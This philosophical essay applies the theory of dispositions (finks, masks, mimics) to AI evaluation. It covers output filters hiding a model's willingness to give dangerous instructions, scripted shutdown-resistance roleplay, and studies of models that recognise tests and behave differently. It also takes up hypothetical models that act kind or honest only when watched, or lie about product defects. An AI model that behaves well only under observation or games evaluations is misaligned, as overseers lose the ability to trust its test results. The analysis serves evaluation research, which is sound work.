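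Hájek agrees with Choi about the sorcerer's glass. He thinks it is fragile in the ordinary sense but is not disposed to break when struck, since the sorcerer would prevent it. He says surroundings affect dispositions all the time. For example, a match in an ordinary kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. Lewis would have to deny this, because he holds that duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions. The dispute depends largely on this premise. Choi argued in *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) that Bird's cases refute the conditional analysis if dispositions are intrinsic, but that the analysis can otherwise survive them.

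Critics also doubt that the defence can be stated in full. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that Choi needs a complete list of the interferences to exclude, and that he seems able to finish it only by adding "and anything else that stops a fragile thing from breaking", which makes the definition circular. It also objects that Gundersen, who relies on standard environments instead, does not say which environments are standard.

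Bird has an objection that would apply even to a complete list. Suppose we define a poison as something that kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison. A cobra bites a man who has taken dimercaprol, and he dies because dimercaprol does nothing against cobra venom. The fact that the venom is poisonous should explain his death, but under this definition it can't, because he had an antidote to another poison in his body and so the stimulus condition was never met.

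### Achilles' heels

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman developed a different objection in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). A defender of the conditional analysis might state one very precise test condition instead of listing interferences, a strategy Manley and Wasserman call "getting specific". Vetter quotes their example in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*. The thing falls on Earth from exactly one metre, through air of a specified density, onto a surface of a specified hardness, which leaves no room for packing.

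Manley and Wasserman imagine a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It withstands heavy blows, but if it falls on one particular corner, at a particular angle and with a particular force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the precise test used exactly those conditions, the block would count as fragile, although it is sturdy. Conversely, a crystal glass that would break in almost any other fall would count as sturdy if it happened to survive the one in the test. Neither case involves a sorcerer, packing or Hater, so excluding interference does not help. They conclude that a disposition depends on what would happen in a suitable proportion of cases.

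Hájek adds cases involving chance. Suppose a glass has a 90 per cent chance of breaking when someone strikes it. We can't say that it *would* break, since it might not, yet it is surely fragile. Turyn makes a similar point against getting specific: the laws of nature may leave the outcome to chance however precisely we describe the fall. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a model with a 90 per cent chance of giving a bad answer may give a good one by chance, without any interference.

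### Packing around a model

These cases apply to trained models if we treat the bare weights as the object that has the disposition. The weights are then like the glass, and whatever a company puts between them and its users is like the packing. The comparison needs care because text that enters a model affects its behaviour more directly than foam affects a glass.

An output filter is the clearest example of a mask. Suppose that a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 20 per cent of runs when asked, and that a separate program blocks 95 per cent of those answers before they reach the user. The user then sees such instructions in 1 per cent of runs. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, just as control rods don't change the uranium in a reactor. An evaluator who tests only the finished service may record a low or zero rate of harm, which is accurate for the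 service but would be a poor guide to what happens if the company publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or a customer buys access without the filter.

Some filters replace the blocked answer with a stock refusal. Such a filter both masks the model's disposition to give instructions and mimics a disposition to refuse. An evaluator who sees only the text "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the model wrote it. She can easily find out if she can see the model's raw output, but it is hard if the company gives her only the access that customers have.

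A system prompt can also mask a disposition. A company might tell a model never to discuss the company's competitors, and the model might comply, although it would discuss them freely without the instruction. Unlike a filter, which blocks a finished answer, the prompt changes the input from which the model computes its answer. This is closer to Bird's antidote, which changes the poisoned body and leaves the poison alone. One could instead say, with Choi and Gundersen, that the model is disposed to discuss competitors only when no instruction forbids it. Researchers sometimes treat system prompts this way, as conditions to vary when measuring a propensity rather than as masks that hide it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using system prompts to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3, scoring its answers, and estimating the underlying propensity from the results.

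Which of the two descriptions to use depends on how people will get access to the model. A company that sells access only to the complete service can reasonably follow Choi and Gundersen and ask what the model does with the filter and the system prompt in place. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights should follow Bird, because people who download them will get the model without either.

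### Scripted roles

Mimics are common in tests of language models because a model will usually play a part. For example, an evaluator might give a model a system prompt describing a ruthless machine that will do anything to survive, then announce that the machine is about to be shut down. If the model writes that it will copy itself to another server, it might be disposed to resist shutdown, but a model with no such disposition might write the same thing because it is good at continuing stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises research on "scheming" in AI systems, makes the related point that models have no single identity and "can be prompted to play a multiplicity of roles". It warns against reading beliefs and goals into a model's output.

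The comparison with the Hater of Styrofoam is inexact, because the Hater tears up the dish himself, whereas the model's own weights produce the threatening text and the script only prompts it. Whether this is mimicry depends on which disposition we have in mind. The model certainly has the disposition to write villainous lines when someone asks for a villain. It may lack the disposition to resist shutdown, if that means resisting without a script that calls for it. Lewis suggested that "fragile" requires breaking by a standard process. A similar requirement could apply here, but there is no agreed account of the standard process behind resisting shutdown.

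Calling the behaviour mimicry does not make it harmless. If the model controls real servers and copies itself while playing the villain, it has made a real copy. A company whose users can write their own scripts has to worry about what its model does in character, just as anyone carrying the iron pot has to worry about the grenade. But mimicry undermines the inference to ordinary use, where nobody has supplied a script. Voudouris and colleagues make a similar complaint about red teaming, the practice of crafting prompts to provoke bad behaviour. They say it cannot separate what a system does only under contrived provocation from what it would reliably do across relevant situations. A provocation that works in one peculiar wording may also reveal an Achilles' heel, which is a weakness of the model itself and not a mimic.

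Scripts can also mimic good traits. A prompt telling a model to be patient and warm may produce kind answers from a model that is otherwise brusque. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs in a sample of conditions are not enough to identify the disposition that produced them, and proposes a test. The evaluator first uses sustained pressure to push the model away from its usual behaviour. She then removes the pressure and measures whether the behaviour returns in comparable situations that do not repeat the original prompt or any cue associated with reward. She also tests a control model that behaved identically during the evaluation but whose behaviour had a different source, such as a prompt instead of training.

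This seems a sound way to catch scripted kindness, since the kindness should fade once nothing in the input prompts it. A slow or partial recovery would be harder to interpret. A stable disposition might also need some cue to appear, so an evaluator who removes every cue may also remove the stimulus along with the script. The control helps because it shows how a model behaves when a prompt is the only source of the trait.

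### Can frozen weights be finkish?

A true fink changes a disposition's causal basis when the stimulus arrives. Filters, prompts and scripts don't change a model's weights, so they are not true finks. Because the weights stay frozen in both testing and deployment, the weights alone cannot have a finkish disposition.

To deal with finks, Lewis added a clause requiring the basis of a disposition, here the weights, to stay the same. A frozen model always meets this condition, so the clause adds nothing to the analysis. What remains is the requirement that the weights, together with the input, cause the behaviour, and this leaves the problems of masks and mimics unsolved for frozen models. A model may still interfere with its own dispositions, for instance by recognising a test, but it does so without any change in its weights.

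Many deployed systems contain more than weights, such as notes they can save and read back later. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) reads its notes before each step. A user tells it to clear out an archive of ten thousand files, and it is disposed to do so. A security program detects the request and immediately writes into the notes that the agent must never delete files without approval. The agent reads this after forty deletions and stops. If we count the notes as part of the system, this is a fink, because the request caused the system to lose its disposition to wipe the archive. If we count only the weights, the note is another input, and the case is a mask.

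The example works because clearing an archive takes time. Bird, asking whether the most basic properties in physics could be finkish, held that a fink is possible only if the manifestation takes time and requires the disposition to persist while it develops. A fink therefore has much more opportunity to act during an overnight job than during a one-line reply. A note can also give an agent a disposition it lacked, as the electro-fink does to the dead wire. An agent not disposed to send customer records to strangers might, when asked for them, download a file that instructs it to send them.

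Changes to a model's weights are usually too slow to be finks for a single answer. Suppose an evaluator reports on Monday that a model explains how to pick locks, and the developer retrains it so that on Friday it refuses. The retraining came too late to prevent Monday's answer, but the two tests examined different causal bases under one product name, so the evaluator needs to record which weights she tested. For a disposition that takes months to show itself, such as gradually making a user dependent, retraining halfway through could be a fink in the full sense.

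A company may also send some requests, such as all questions about weapons, to a more cautious model. This resembles a case Lewis described, in which a glass has one structure that makes it fragile and, when struck, would exchange it for another that also makes it fragile. The glass would break, but its breaking would not manifest its original fragility. If both models would refuse a question about weapons, a test of the service correctly indicates that the main model would refuse, even though the refusal comes from the other model. If only the cautious model would refuse, the main model's disposition to answer does not show in the test, though it may when a question is worded so that the service does not recognise it as being about weapons.

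The table assumes that a tester is looking for an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions or wiping an archive. The model passes a test if the behaviour does not appear and fails if it does.

| Classic case | Counterpart in a model | What a passed test shows | What a failed test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live wire, electro-fink on reverse cycle | A request triggers a change in stored notes that stops the behaviour | The system did not complete the behaviour this time. It may have had the disposition until the request arrived, and an earlier copy may still have it. | The change came too late or did not work, and the system had the disposition. |
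| Dead wire, electro-fink | A request triggers a change in stored notes that brings about the behaviour | The change did not happen or was not enough. The unchanged system probably lacks the disposition too. | The system has the disposition now. It may have lacked it before the test. |
| Packed glass, poison with antidote | An output filter or a forbidding system prompt | The service withheld the behaviour. The weights may still be disposed to it. | The weights can produce the behaviour, and the protection did not stop it. |
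| Styrofoam dish and its Hater | A scripted role that calls for the behaviour | The script did not bring out the behaviour, which is some evidence against the disposition. | The model plays the part. It may not behave this way without a script. |
| Concrete block with an Achilles' heel | One odd prompt that sets off the behaviour, with no outside interference | The test probably missed the weak spot. | A weak spot exists. The behaviour may be absent almost everywhere else. |

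## When the interference comes from inside the model

A filter or a layer of foam sits outside the thing it protects. Training can put interference inside a model's weights, for example by making the model refuse dangerous requests, or by enabling it to detect a test and behave differently during it. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can keep a disposition that something inside it always blocks. To apply their arguments to a model, we first have to decide what counts as part of the model.

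### Where the object ends

Voudouris and colleagues point out that the word "model" may refer not only to the bare network, or to the network with its system prompt and filters, but also to that system in a running exchange with users, or to a whole product with search tools and fact-checkers. They compare a fragile glass with the same glass in a protective box. Someone who drops the box and finds no damage has tested the glass and box together, and a strong enough shake will still break the glass. They advise always evaluating the system that users meet, and examining the bare model more thoroughly where safety is at stake.

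In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird draw three boundaries around parts of the same reactor, a uranium pile with boron rods. The uranium alone keeps its disposition to melt down, as in Bird's original example. The uranium together with the raised rods is also disposed to melt down, but finkishly, since a fail-safe mechanism outside this pair would lower the rods if the radiation rose. If the object also includes the mechanism, it has no disposition to melt down as long as the mechanism works.

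Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on a purchased model that, without instructions, would give a customer's address to anyone who asked. The bank's system prompt forbids this. The model obeys the prompt in 98 runs out of 100, and a filter catches the address in the other two. "It doesn't give out addresses" is true of the bank's product, but not of the model with its prompt or the model alone. A dentist who buys the same model and writes a different prompt can learn very little from the bank's test results.

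When the interference comes from a filter or system prompt, it helps to ask who will get access to what, because someone could get the model without that filter or prompt. This doesn't help when the interference is in the weights, because there is no smaller working part without it that anyone could buy, publish or steal.

### Can an object block its own disposition?

Handfield and Bird argue that an object can't keep a disposition if something inside it would stop the disposition from showing. They change Lewis's story of a sorcerer who guards a fragile glass. In their version, he enchants the glass in advance, giving it an inner property that would make it lose its fragile structure as soon as it was struck. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. On this view, the sorcerer removed its fragility by adding a property, without changing its molecular structure.

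They make the same claim about masks. Joon is lactose intolerant because his body does not make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. When he mixes lactase into a milky drink, he feels fine because the lactase acts as an antidote, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would describe him as a lactose-intolerant man whose enzymes mask his condition.

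Handfield and Bird were criticizing a theory of what it is to follow a rule, such as the rule for addition. People who know how to add still make mistakes, and C. B. Martin and John Heil had suggested that such people have the disposition to add correctly but that something interferes with it. Handfield and Bird accept this when a loud noise makes someone slip. But a man adding 187 and 23 in a silent room, with plenty of paper and coffee, may forget to carry, and then the cause of the error is in him. They conclude that he does not have a straightforward disposition to give the right answer. A similar question arises when a developer says that a model is honest underneath but too eager to please.

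Choi had already proposed a test that gives the same results. When it is unclear whether an object has a disposition, he asks whether an exact inner duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, could clearly have the disposition. A packed glass passes because an unpacked duplicate breaks. The enchanted glass fails because every duplicate is also enchanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi also imagines a triangle with an inner property that would turn it into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners. It is still a triangle, but he says a glass that would lose its structure if struck is not fragile. He uses this contrast to distinguish dispositions from categorical properties such as shape.

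Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and Lauren Ashwell, among others, think that an object can have a disposition even if something inside the object always blocks it. Clarke imagines a strong man who acquires an inner property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Until he touches a heavy object, he has the same muscles that make other people strong. Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. Someone who swallows it whole comes to no harm, but peeling the berry doesn't seem to make it poisonous, which suggests that it already was.

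Choi replies that this reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. Aluminium has the same kind of microstructure as metals that rust, and it avoids rusting only because its first contact with oxygen produces a dense protective layer. A flying bird has the weight that makes other objects fall. If the strong man is still strong because he has the muscles, then aluminium is disposed to rust and a healthy bird is disposed to drop out of the sky. Choi thinks Clarke has no principled way to accept the claim about the strong man and reject the one about aluminium.

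Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, argues that such dispositions are possible, using an imaginary robot called Batfink. The charge from its battery would kill anyone who touched it, but a device inside the robot, the modulator, disconnects the battery whenever a living being makes contact. Choi would have to say that Batfink is not disposed to electrocute people, but would become so if someone took the modulator out. By stipulation, removing the modulator changes nothing else about the robot, so the robot gains only the property of lacking a modulator. Tugby argues that an absence can't be the causal ground of a disposition, and concludes that the battery gave the robot its disposition all along.

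From this he draws a test. An object has a disposition that it blocks internally if two conditions hold:

1. It has a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition.
2. The part that does the blocking can be removed without making any other positive change to the object.

Batfink meets both conditions. Aluminium fails the second, because forming the protective skin is part of its nature, and a substance that did not form it would not be aluminium. Tugby accepts that the bird meets both, and says it *is* disposed to fall, which is why it has to work hard to stay up.

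The premise about absences is open to doubt. Pulling the plug out of a rowing boat adds nothing to the boat, yet most people would say the boat becomes disposed to sink only once the plug is out. Even if the argument fails, the second condition is useful because it gives us a question to put to an engineer, namely what would remain if the safeguard were gone.

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, attributes the problem to how dispositions are described. A metallurgist working at 10 to 20 kelvin sorts metal rods by whether they are disposed to break when dropped. At home, at ordinary temperatures, she would classify all the same rods as unbreakable. The two classifications don't contradict each other, because a disposition is not fully specified until the circumstances are. Similarly, it is not absurd to say that a bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at an altitude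 of 10 to 20 kilometres.

Kittle adds that dispositions differ in strength. An irascible man may get angry only half the times he is provoked. Clarke recalls breaking free of the defenders in a childhood game of American football and dropping the ball before he reached the goal. If a good player scores in 30 per cent of such runs, and someone who drops the ball in 20 per cent counts as clumsy, the same boy can be disposed both to score and to drop the ball, and here the second disposition masked the first. Kittle holds that ascribing two opposed dispositions to one object is absurd only if both are strong and their circumstances are the same or one set falls within the other.

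This fits language models well, since their answers vary from run to run. A model that refuses a dangerous request in 97 per cent of runs is disposed to refuse it. If the request is dangerous enough that a 1 per cent chance of an answer matters, the model is also disposed to answer it. A model can have both dispositions, and a developer who reports only the first gives an incomplete account.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), writing about artificial and human intelligence in *Extended Intelligence*, reach the stricter conclusion. They call a system that is its own fink an "autofink" and offer a short proof that none exist. If a system has a disposition, it would respond to the stimulus. If one of its own parts prevents the response, it would not respond. So it can't have both the disposition and such a part, and anyone who seems to have found an autofink has either picked the wrong system or credited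 it with a disposition it lacks. The proof will not persuade Clarke, who denies that a disposition guarantees the response. It is still useful as a working rule, because evaluators who follow it will check which system the test was about.

### A model that refuses

Suppose a model explains how to make a certain poison when asked. Its developer trains it further, and afterwards it refuses in every test. The refusal comes from the weights, just as the explanation did.

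The further training might have destroyed the knowledge, so that no prompt could bring out a correct answer. It might have left the knowledge in place but changed what the model does when asked for it. Or the old tendency to answer might survive alongside a newer, stronger tendency to refuse. Choi's test treats the last two cases alike. Every copy of the weights includes the effects of the training, so if the model always refuses, it is not disposed to answer. Clarke could say that in the last case the model is still disposed to answer, but the refusal masks the disposition.

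Tugby's second condition makes this something researchers could in principle investigate, but it is harder to apply to a network than to a robot. Batfink's modulator is a separate part, whereas training adjusts weights throughout the network, and the same weights may contribute to both refusing a request and understanding it. It is also unclear what counts as removing something, since changing a weight from 0.3 to zero alters the arithmetic as much as raising it to 0.6. If researchers could isolate whatever produces the refusal and leave everything else working, the model would resemble the robot. It would be more like aluminium if they could suppress the refusal only by substantially rebuilding the network.

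Several kinds of evidence would bear on the question:

- In a closed research setting, researchers could intervene on the network's internal processing and see whether correct answers return. An intervention that contains no chemistry can't teach a model chemistry, so accurate answers would mean that the knowledge had survived.
- They could compare how much new training the model needs before it answers correctly with how much a similar model needs that never had the knowledge. Equal amounts would suggest that the knowledge is gone, and a much smaller amount that it was only blocked.
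- They could check whether refusals hold when features of the request that should make no difference vary.

The last kind of evidence already exists for some models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, first unchanged and then with added descriptions of the situation. Qwen2-7B complied about 30 percentage points more often when told the situation was hypothetical. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so whatever produced the extra answers was already present when the model refused the plain requests. In Kittle's terms, the model had a disposition to refuse in one set of circumstances and a weaker one in another.

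This does not establish that safety training in general only suppresses behaviour. Nayan and colleagues describe the models that reacted this way as lightly aligned, meaning they had received little safety training. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a plain request and a modified one showed a statistically significant difference in either direction. A model that refused under every description may have lost the disposition, or it may have a block that none of the tested descriptions affected.

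How much the distinction matters depends on who can change the weights. If a company keeps them on its own servers and users can only send text, users should expect the same behavior whether the model is "not disposed to answer" or "disposed to answer but always blocks the answer". The two descriptions differ as warnings to someone about to publish the weights, because other people can then train the model further. Tugby allows that aluminium has the capability to gain the disposition to rust if someone changes it substantially. A follower of Choi could say the same about the model and the disposition to answer, and the practical question would then be how substantial the changes have to be.

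### Models that recognise tests

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may block a disposition only during tests, whereas a refusal that never fails blocks it everywhere. "Awareness" here means only that something in the network's processing distinguishes tests from ordinary use and that the output depends on the distinction. It need not imply consciousness. For instance, a model might be disposed to invent sources when a search finds nothing, but not do so when its processing classifies the situation as a test.

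The dispute between Choi and Clarke matters less in this case, because the model does invent sources in ordinary use, and even Choi can say that it is disposed to do so there. For testers, though, this interference is worse than a constant block, because it operates just when they test the model.

Developers have reported test awareness in their own models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026. It also describes a case from one of the Anthropic documents in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had mentioned so often that it might be in a test that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

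The simplest way to detect test awareness is to show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. Nayan and colleagues did this with 37 publicly available models and 500 transcripts. They scored each model by the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

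Some of this ability is only recognising the layout of exam questions. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts that vary benchmark format and testing purpose independently, so that some real requests look like exam questions and some tests look like chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. A tester could fool such a model by rewriting the questions in a casual style, and a user who pasted in a numbered list of questions might trigger its test behaviour by accident.

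Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each of its successive layers as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues used sixteen pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for one from those for the other and averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space. A new prompt's position along this direction indicates how test-like the network's representation of it is. In all six models they studied, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, the best layer separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

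They also tried random directions and concluded that the separation is not a generic property of the activations. The direction could still be responding to the style of benchmark questions, since the conversations and the questions differed in style as well as in purpose. Nayan and colleagues give some reason to think that more than style is involved. After they rewrote the prompts so that the models' stated judgments fell below chance, their measurements of activations still separated tests from ordinary use almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98.

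A model can represent the difference without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues drew three answers from each model to each of 1,000 honesty questions and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how clearly each answer revealed awareness of a test, from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers scored 0, and no more than 0.2 per cent scored 2 or 3. They had told the rating model to choose the lower score when in doubt, so the ratings may somewhat understate how much awareness the answers revealed. Prompts that looked more test-like inside the network did not reliably lead to more remarks about testing. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no better than with a random direction.

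An evaluator who finds no mention of a test in a model's written reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model did not recognise one. A remark about testing is evidence of recognition, but a model could also write one because such remarks are common in its training text, with no effect on what it does next.

Heidari and colleagues tested whether the internal direction has any effect by adding it to the activations of four models as they wrote, a technique known as steering. Pushing the activations towards the test-like end raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the scale of 0 to 3. Pushing them the other way did not consistently lower it, but the ratings were already so close to zero that they could hardly fall. Strong pushes sometimes broke the models, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. The experiment shows that the direction can cause a model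 to talk about being tested, but it did not measure whether the model became more honest or more careful.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues measured this more directly by keeping a request the same and changing what the model was told about the situation. In one experiment, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 2,587 tasks in two versions, one presented as real and the other as hypothetical. The model flatly refused 16.5 per cent of the real versions and 10.7 per cent of the hypothetical ones. It carried out nearly the same share of each, 11.2 per cent of the real and 11.4 per cent of the hypothetical, and most of the difference in refusals was made up by ambiguous answers. Its written reasoning contained signs of test awareness in 1.7 per cent of the real cases and 3.9 per cent of the hypothetical ones.

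The results with harmful requests are harder to fit to the usual worry. Averaged over 35 models, compliance was 18.0 per cent for plain requests, 12.2 per cent when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and 13.2 per cent when it stated that a grader would assess the answer. Compliance fell much further in some models, by as much as 44 percentage points. When harmless requests were measured repeatedly with identical prompts, the results differed by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, so noise in the procedure does not explain the changes.

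A model that behaved well only for graders should have become less careful when told that the situation was real. These models became more careful in both conditions, and less careful, if they changed at all, when the situation was hypothetical. Nayan and colleagues say benchmark results overstate how safely a model will behave in use. For these models, the results may sometimes understate it, because a test that looks like a made-up scenario could bring out harmful answers that a real situation would not. The models may also have taken an explicit claim that a situation is real as a sign of a test, since ordinary users seldom say so.

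Models that were better at telling test transcripts from ordinary ones were less resistant to the added descriptions, with a correlation of −0.79. This was the only significant correlation among the fifteen that Nayan and colleagues computed between their measures. Recognising tests, changing behaviour in response, and being open to steering seem largely separate, so a low score on one is weak evidence about the others.

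A model can distort test results even if it recognises tests unreliably. Suppose a model invents sources in 9 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. Suppose also that it classifies two-thirds of tests correctly but mistakes a third of ordinary conversations for tests, which is roughly what a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 can achieve. Testers will then find invented sources in 3 per cent of cases and users in 6 per cent. The tests reveal the problem but understate its rate by half. If the model recognised every test, testers would find no invented sources.

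Both studies link the ability to recognise tests to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Nayan and colleagues found that this training raised detection scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models, while making a model ten times larger raised them by about 0.07. Heidari and colleagues compared successive training stages of the Olmo models. The raw versions already represented the difference between tests and real use, and the first round of training on example answers strengthened that representation. In the smaller Olmo model, that round also raised the share of answers with some sign of test awareness from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. Developers therefore can't assume that a model lacks test awareness just because nobody trained it to have any.

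### Kindness that depends on being watched

A model might be kind when it classifies a conversation as under review and indifferent otherwise. One description is that it lacks kindness and mimics it, because something else in the weights, such as a tendency to do what reviewers reward, produces the behaviour typical of kindness. Another is that it has a real but narrower disposition to be kind when it registers that someone is watching. Kittle's metallurgist would find the second description natural, since her rods are disposed to break at 10 kelvin but not at room temperature.

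The two descriptions agree about unwatched conversations, but they make different predictions about some watched ones.

| Situation | If the model mimics kindness | If it has the narrower disposition |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary conversation with no sign of a reviewer | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| A test that the model does not recognise | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| An ordinary conversation that wrongly appears to be under review | Kind where a reviewer would notice | Kind throughout |
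| A reviewed conversation in which the kind answer is one that reviewers tend to mark down, such as an unwelcome warning | Gives the answer that reviewers like | Gives the warning |
| A reviewed task with one part that reviewers can't see | Careless in the hidden part | Careful in the hidden part too |

A tester deciding whether to release the model to the public does not need to choose between the descriptions. Either way, the model will be indifferent to users when it is not under review. A tester who reported it as "kind" because of how it behaved in tests it recognised would be wrongly applying a label from test conditions to ordinary use.

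The distinction matters to a developer who wants to repair the model. If the disposition is real but narrow, a truthful notice that every conversation may be reviewed might extend the kindness to all of them. If the model is only mimicking kindness, the notice would extend only the appearance, and the model would still fail people whenever the kind response differed from the one a reviewer would approve. The last two rows of the table describe the experiments that would distinguish these cases.

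Clarke's side of the dispute could also hold that the model is kind but something masks its kindness in ordinary conversations. A tendency to finish quickly might do this if it were strong in everyday use and weak whenever a review seemed likely. If so, the model would be kind once the pressure to finish was gone, even with no sign of a reviewer, whereas a model disposed to be kind only when watched would not. Testers could check this by giving the model an unhurried task that contains no hint of a test. They would have to examine the network's activations as well as its words, since a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

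## What counts as normal conditions for a disposition

Suppose a model is kind when it has plenty of time and curt during a long job. One evaluator says the pressure to finish masks its kindness. Another replies that long jobs are most of what the model does, so it isn't kind. They have the same test results but disagree about which conditions are normal. Philosophers have had a similar argument about the dispositions of glasses and wires, and the usual proposal is to add "other things being equal" to the conditional that defines the disposition.

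### "Other things being equal"

Things often fail to do what they are disposed to do, for ordinary reasons. Michael Fara points out in *Dispositions and habituals* (2005) that wood does not burn when heated in a vacuum chamber, and pastries do not go bad if a baker lacquers them for a window display. The wood is still disposed to burn and the pastries to go bad, so the simple conditional analysis gets both wrong. The natural repair is to say that a glass is fragile if it would break if struck *in normal conditions*, or *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that the definition of a word like "fragile" contains a hidden condition of this kind.

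It is hard to say what the proviso excludes. C. B. Martin, who invented the electro-fink, considered the sentence "if a conductor touches the wire and other things are equal, current flows". As Yli-Vakkuri (2010) restates his objection in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, the proviso has to exclude electro-finks, antidotes and every other device that could make the simple conditional true of a dead wire or false of a live one. These devices seem to have nothing in common except that effect, so we would have to know whether the wire is live before we could tell which cases to exclude. Martin accepted that the conditional with the proviso is true exactly when the wire is live, but he denied that it could explain what "live" means, because nobody could apply it without already understanding that word.

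A stronger version of the objection, which the encyclopedia attributes to Martin, Bird and Fara among others, is that the proviso makes the conditional empty. "It would break if someone struck it, other things being equal" would then mean only that it would break unless it didn't, which is also true of an anvil, even though anvils aren't fragile.

"Normal" cannot just mean "usual", because masks are often usual. Fara is disposed to fall asleep when he is tired, but street noise regularly keeps him awake. A rubber cylinder is disposed to roll down a slope, but brakes prevent this in every car parked on a hill. *Teleological Dispositions* quotes these examples and adds an argument about the poison and its antidote. When someone survives by taking the antidote, we naturally say that the poison would normally have killed him. But the poison normally kills because it is disposed to kill, so normality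 depends on the disposition and cannot be used to explain it.

Suppose a developer claims that its model is honest in normal conditions. A tester finds that the model lies about a product's defects when the system prompt sets a sales target, and the developer replies that sales targets are abnormal. Another tester finds that it lies to users who seem upset, and the developer calls that abnormal too. If the only reason for calling these conditions abnormal is that the model lied in them, nothing the model did could show that the developer's claim was false.

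### Replies to the charge

Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, rewrites the conditional as "if the thing were stressed in circumstances of a kind C, it would break". The stress itself must not end these circumstances, which excludes a floor that softens whenever a glass lands on it. He thinks nobody needs to be able to list the kinds, as long as they exist and are common enough that someone who knows a glass is fragile can safely infer, in practice, that it would break if stressed. He treats the remaining vagueness as harmless. The size that counts as large differs between mice and elephants, and nobody concludes that "large" has no content. He also accepts some circularity, because we learn many concepts in groups. For instance, "force" and "mass" each occur in the laws we use to apply the other.

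The encyclopedia lists Jesse Steinberg with Mellor among those who think the risk of the proviso being empty does no harm. Jerry Fodor made a related point about psychology, whose laws have exceptions that nobody can fully list. The generalization that the moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead is informative even if the illusion fails for someone. Steinberg and Steinberg go further and argue that causal concepts can spell out the proviso, so that it is neither empty nor hopelessly vague.

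Choi's version excludes finks, masks and mimics by name. It is not trivial either, because an anvil would survive a blow with none of them at work and so does not count as fragile. He thinks this exclusion is part of the meaning of "fragile" in every context, whereas "poisonous" can mean poisonous to people in one context and to dogs in another. His version still faces the objection that nobody can complete the list of interferences without circularity.

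Mellor's reply seems the most useful one for testers, because it allows the claim that a model is honest to be false. If a model is honest only in circumstances that hardly ever arise, users cannot safely infer that it will be honest with them. But his reply also makes the truth of the claim depend on who relies on it, since people differ in which circumstances they commonly meet and in how safe they need an inference to be.

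Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, treat a disposition as a causal structure in which bringing about the stimulus raises the probability of the manifestation in certain circumstances, rather than under a single set of normal conditions. One disposition can therefore underlie different behaviour in different circumstances. Applied to a model, this would mean reporting its behaviour separately for each circumstance, much as Voudouris and colleagues recommend. However, raising the probability is a weak requirement, since a model that stopped 10 per cent of the time when told to, and never otherwise, would meet it.

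### Habits and their exceptions

Fara's own account starts from sentences about habits, such as "Mary smokes when she gets home from work". Linguists call these habituals, and they tolerate exceptions. The sentence about Mary can be true even if she skipped her cigarette last Tuesday. He proposes:

*x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some inner property in virtue of which x Ms when C.*

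The last clause, "x Ms when C", is a habitual. For Fara, a habitual is true if all its exceptions are permissible. If C never actually occurs, we look at the possible situations where it does that are most like the actual world. Otherwise, "this toaster oven crushes oranges when it's switched on" would be true of an oven that nobody ever switches on.

Yli-Vakkuri argues that this brings back the old proviso. "Every exception is permissible" is equivalent to "it happens in every case apart from the permissible exceptions", just as "all of the pupil's absences were excused" is equivalent to "the pupil attended every class except when he had an excuse". This is as uninformative as "other things being equal" until someone says which exceptions are permissible. Fara could instead leave habituals unanalysed, but the account then gives wrong answers. If Mary's roommates confiscate her cigarettes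 every evening, she is still disposed to smoke when she gets home, although the habitual "Mary smokes when she gets home" is false.

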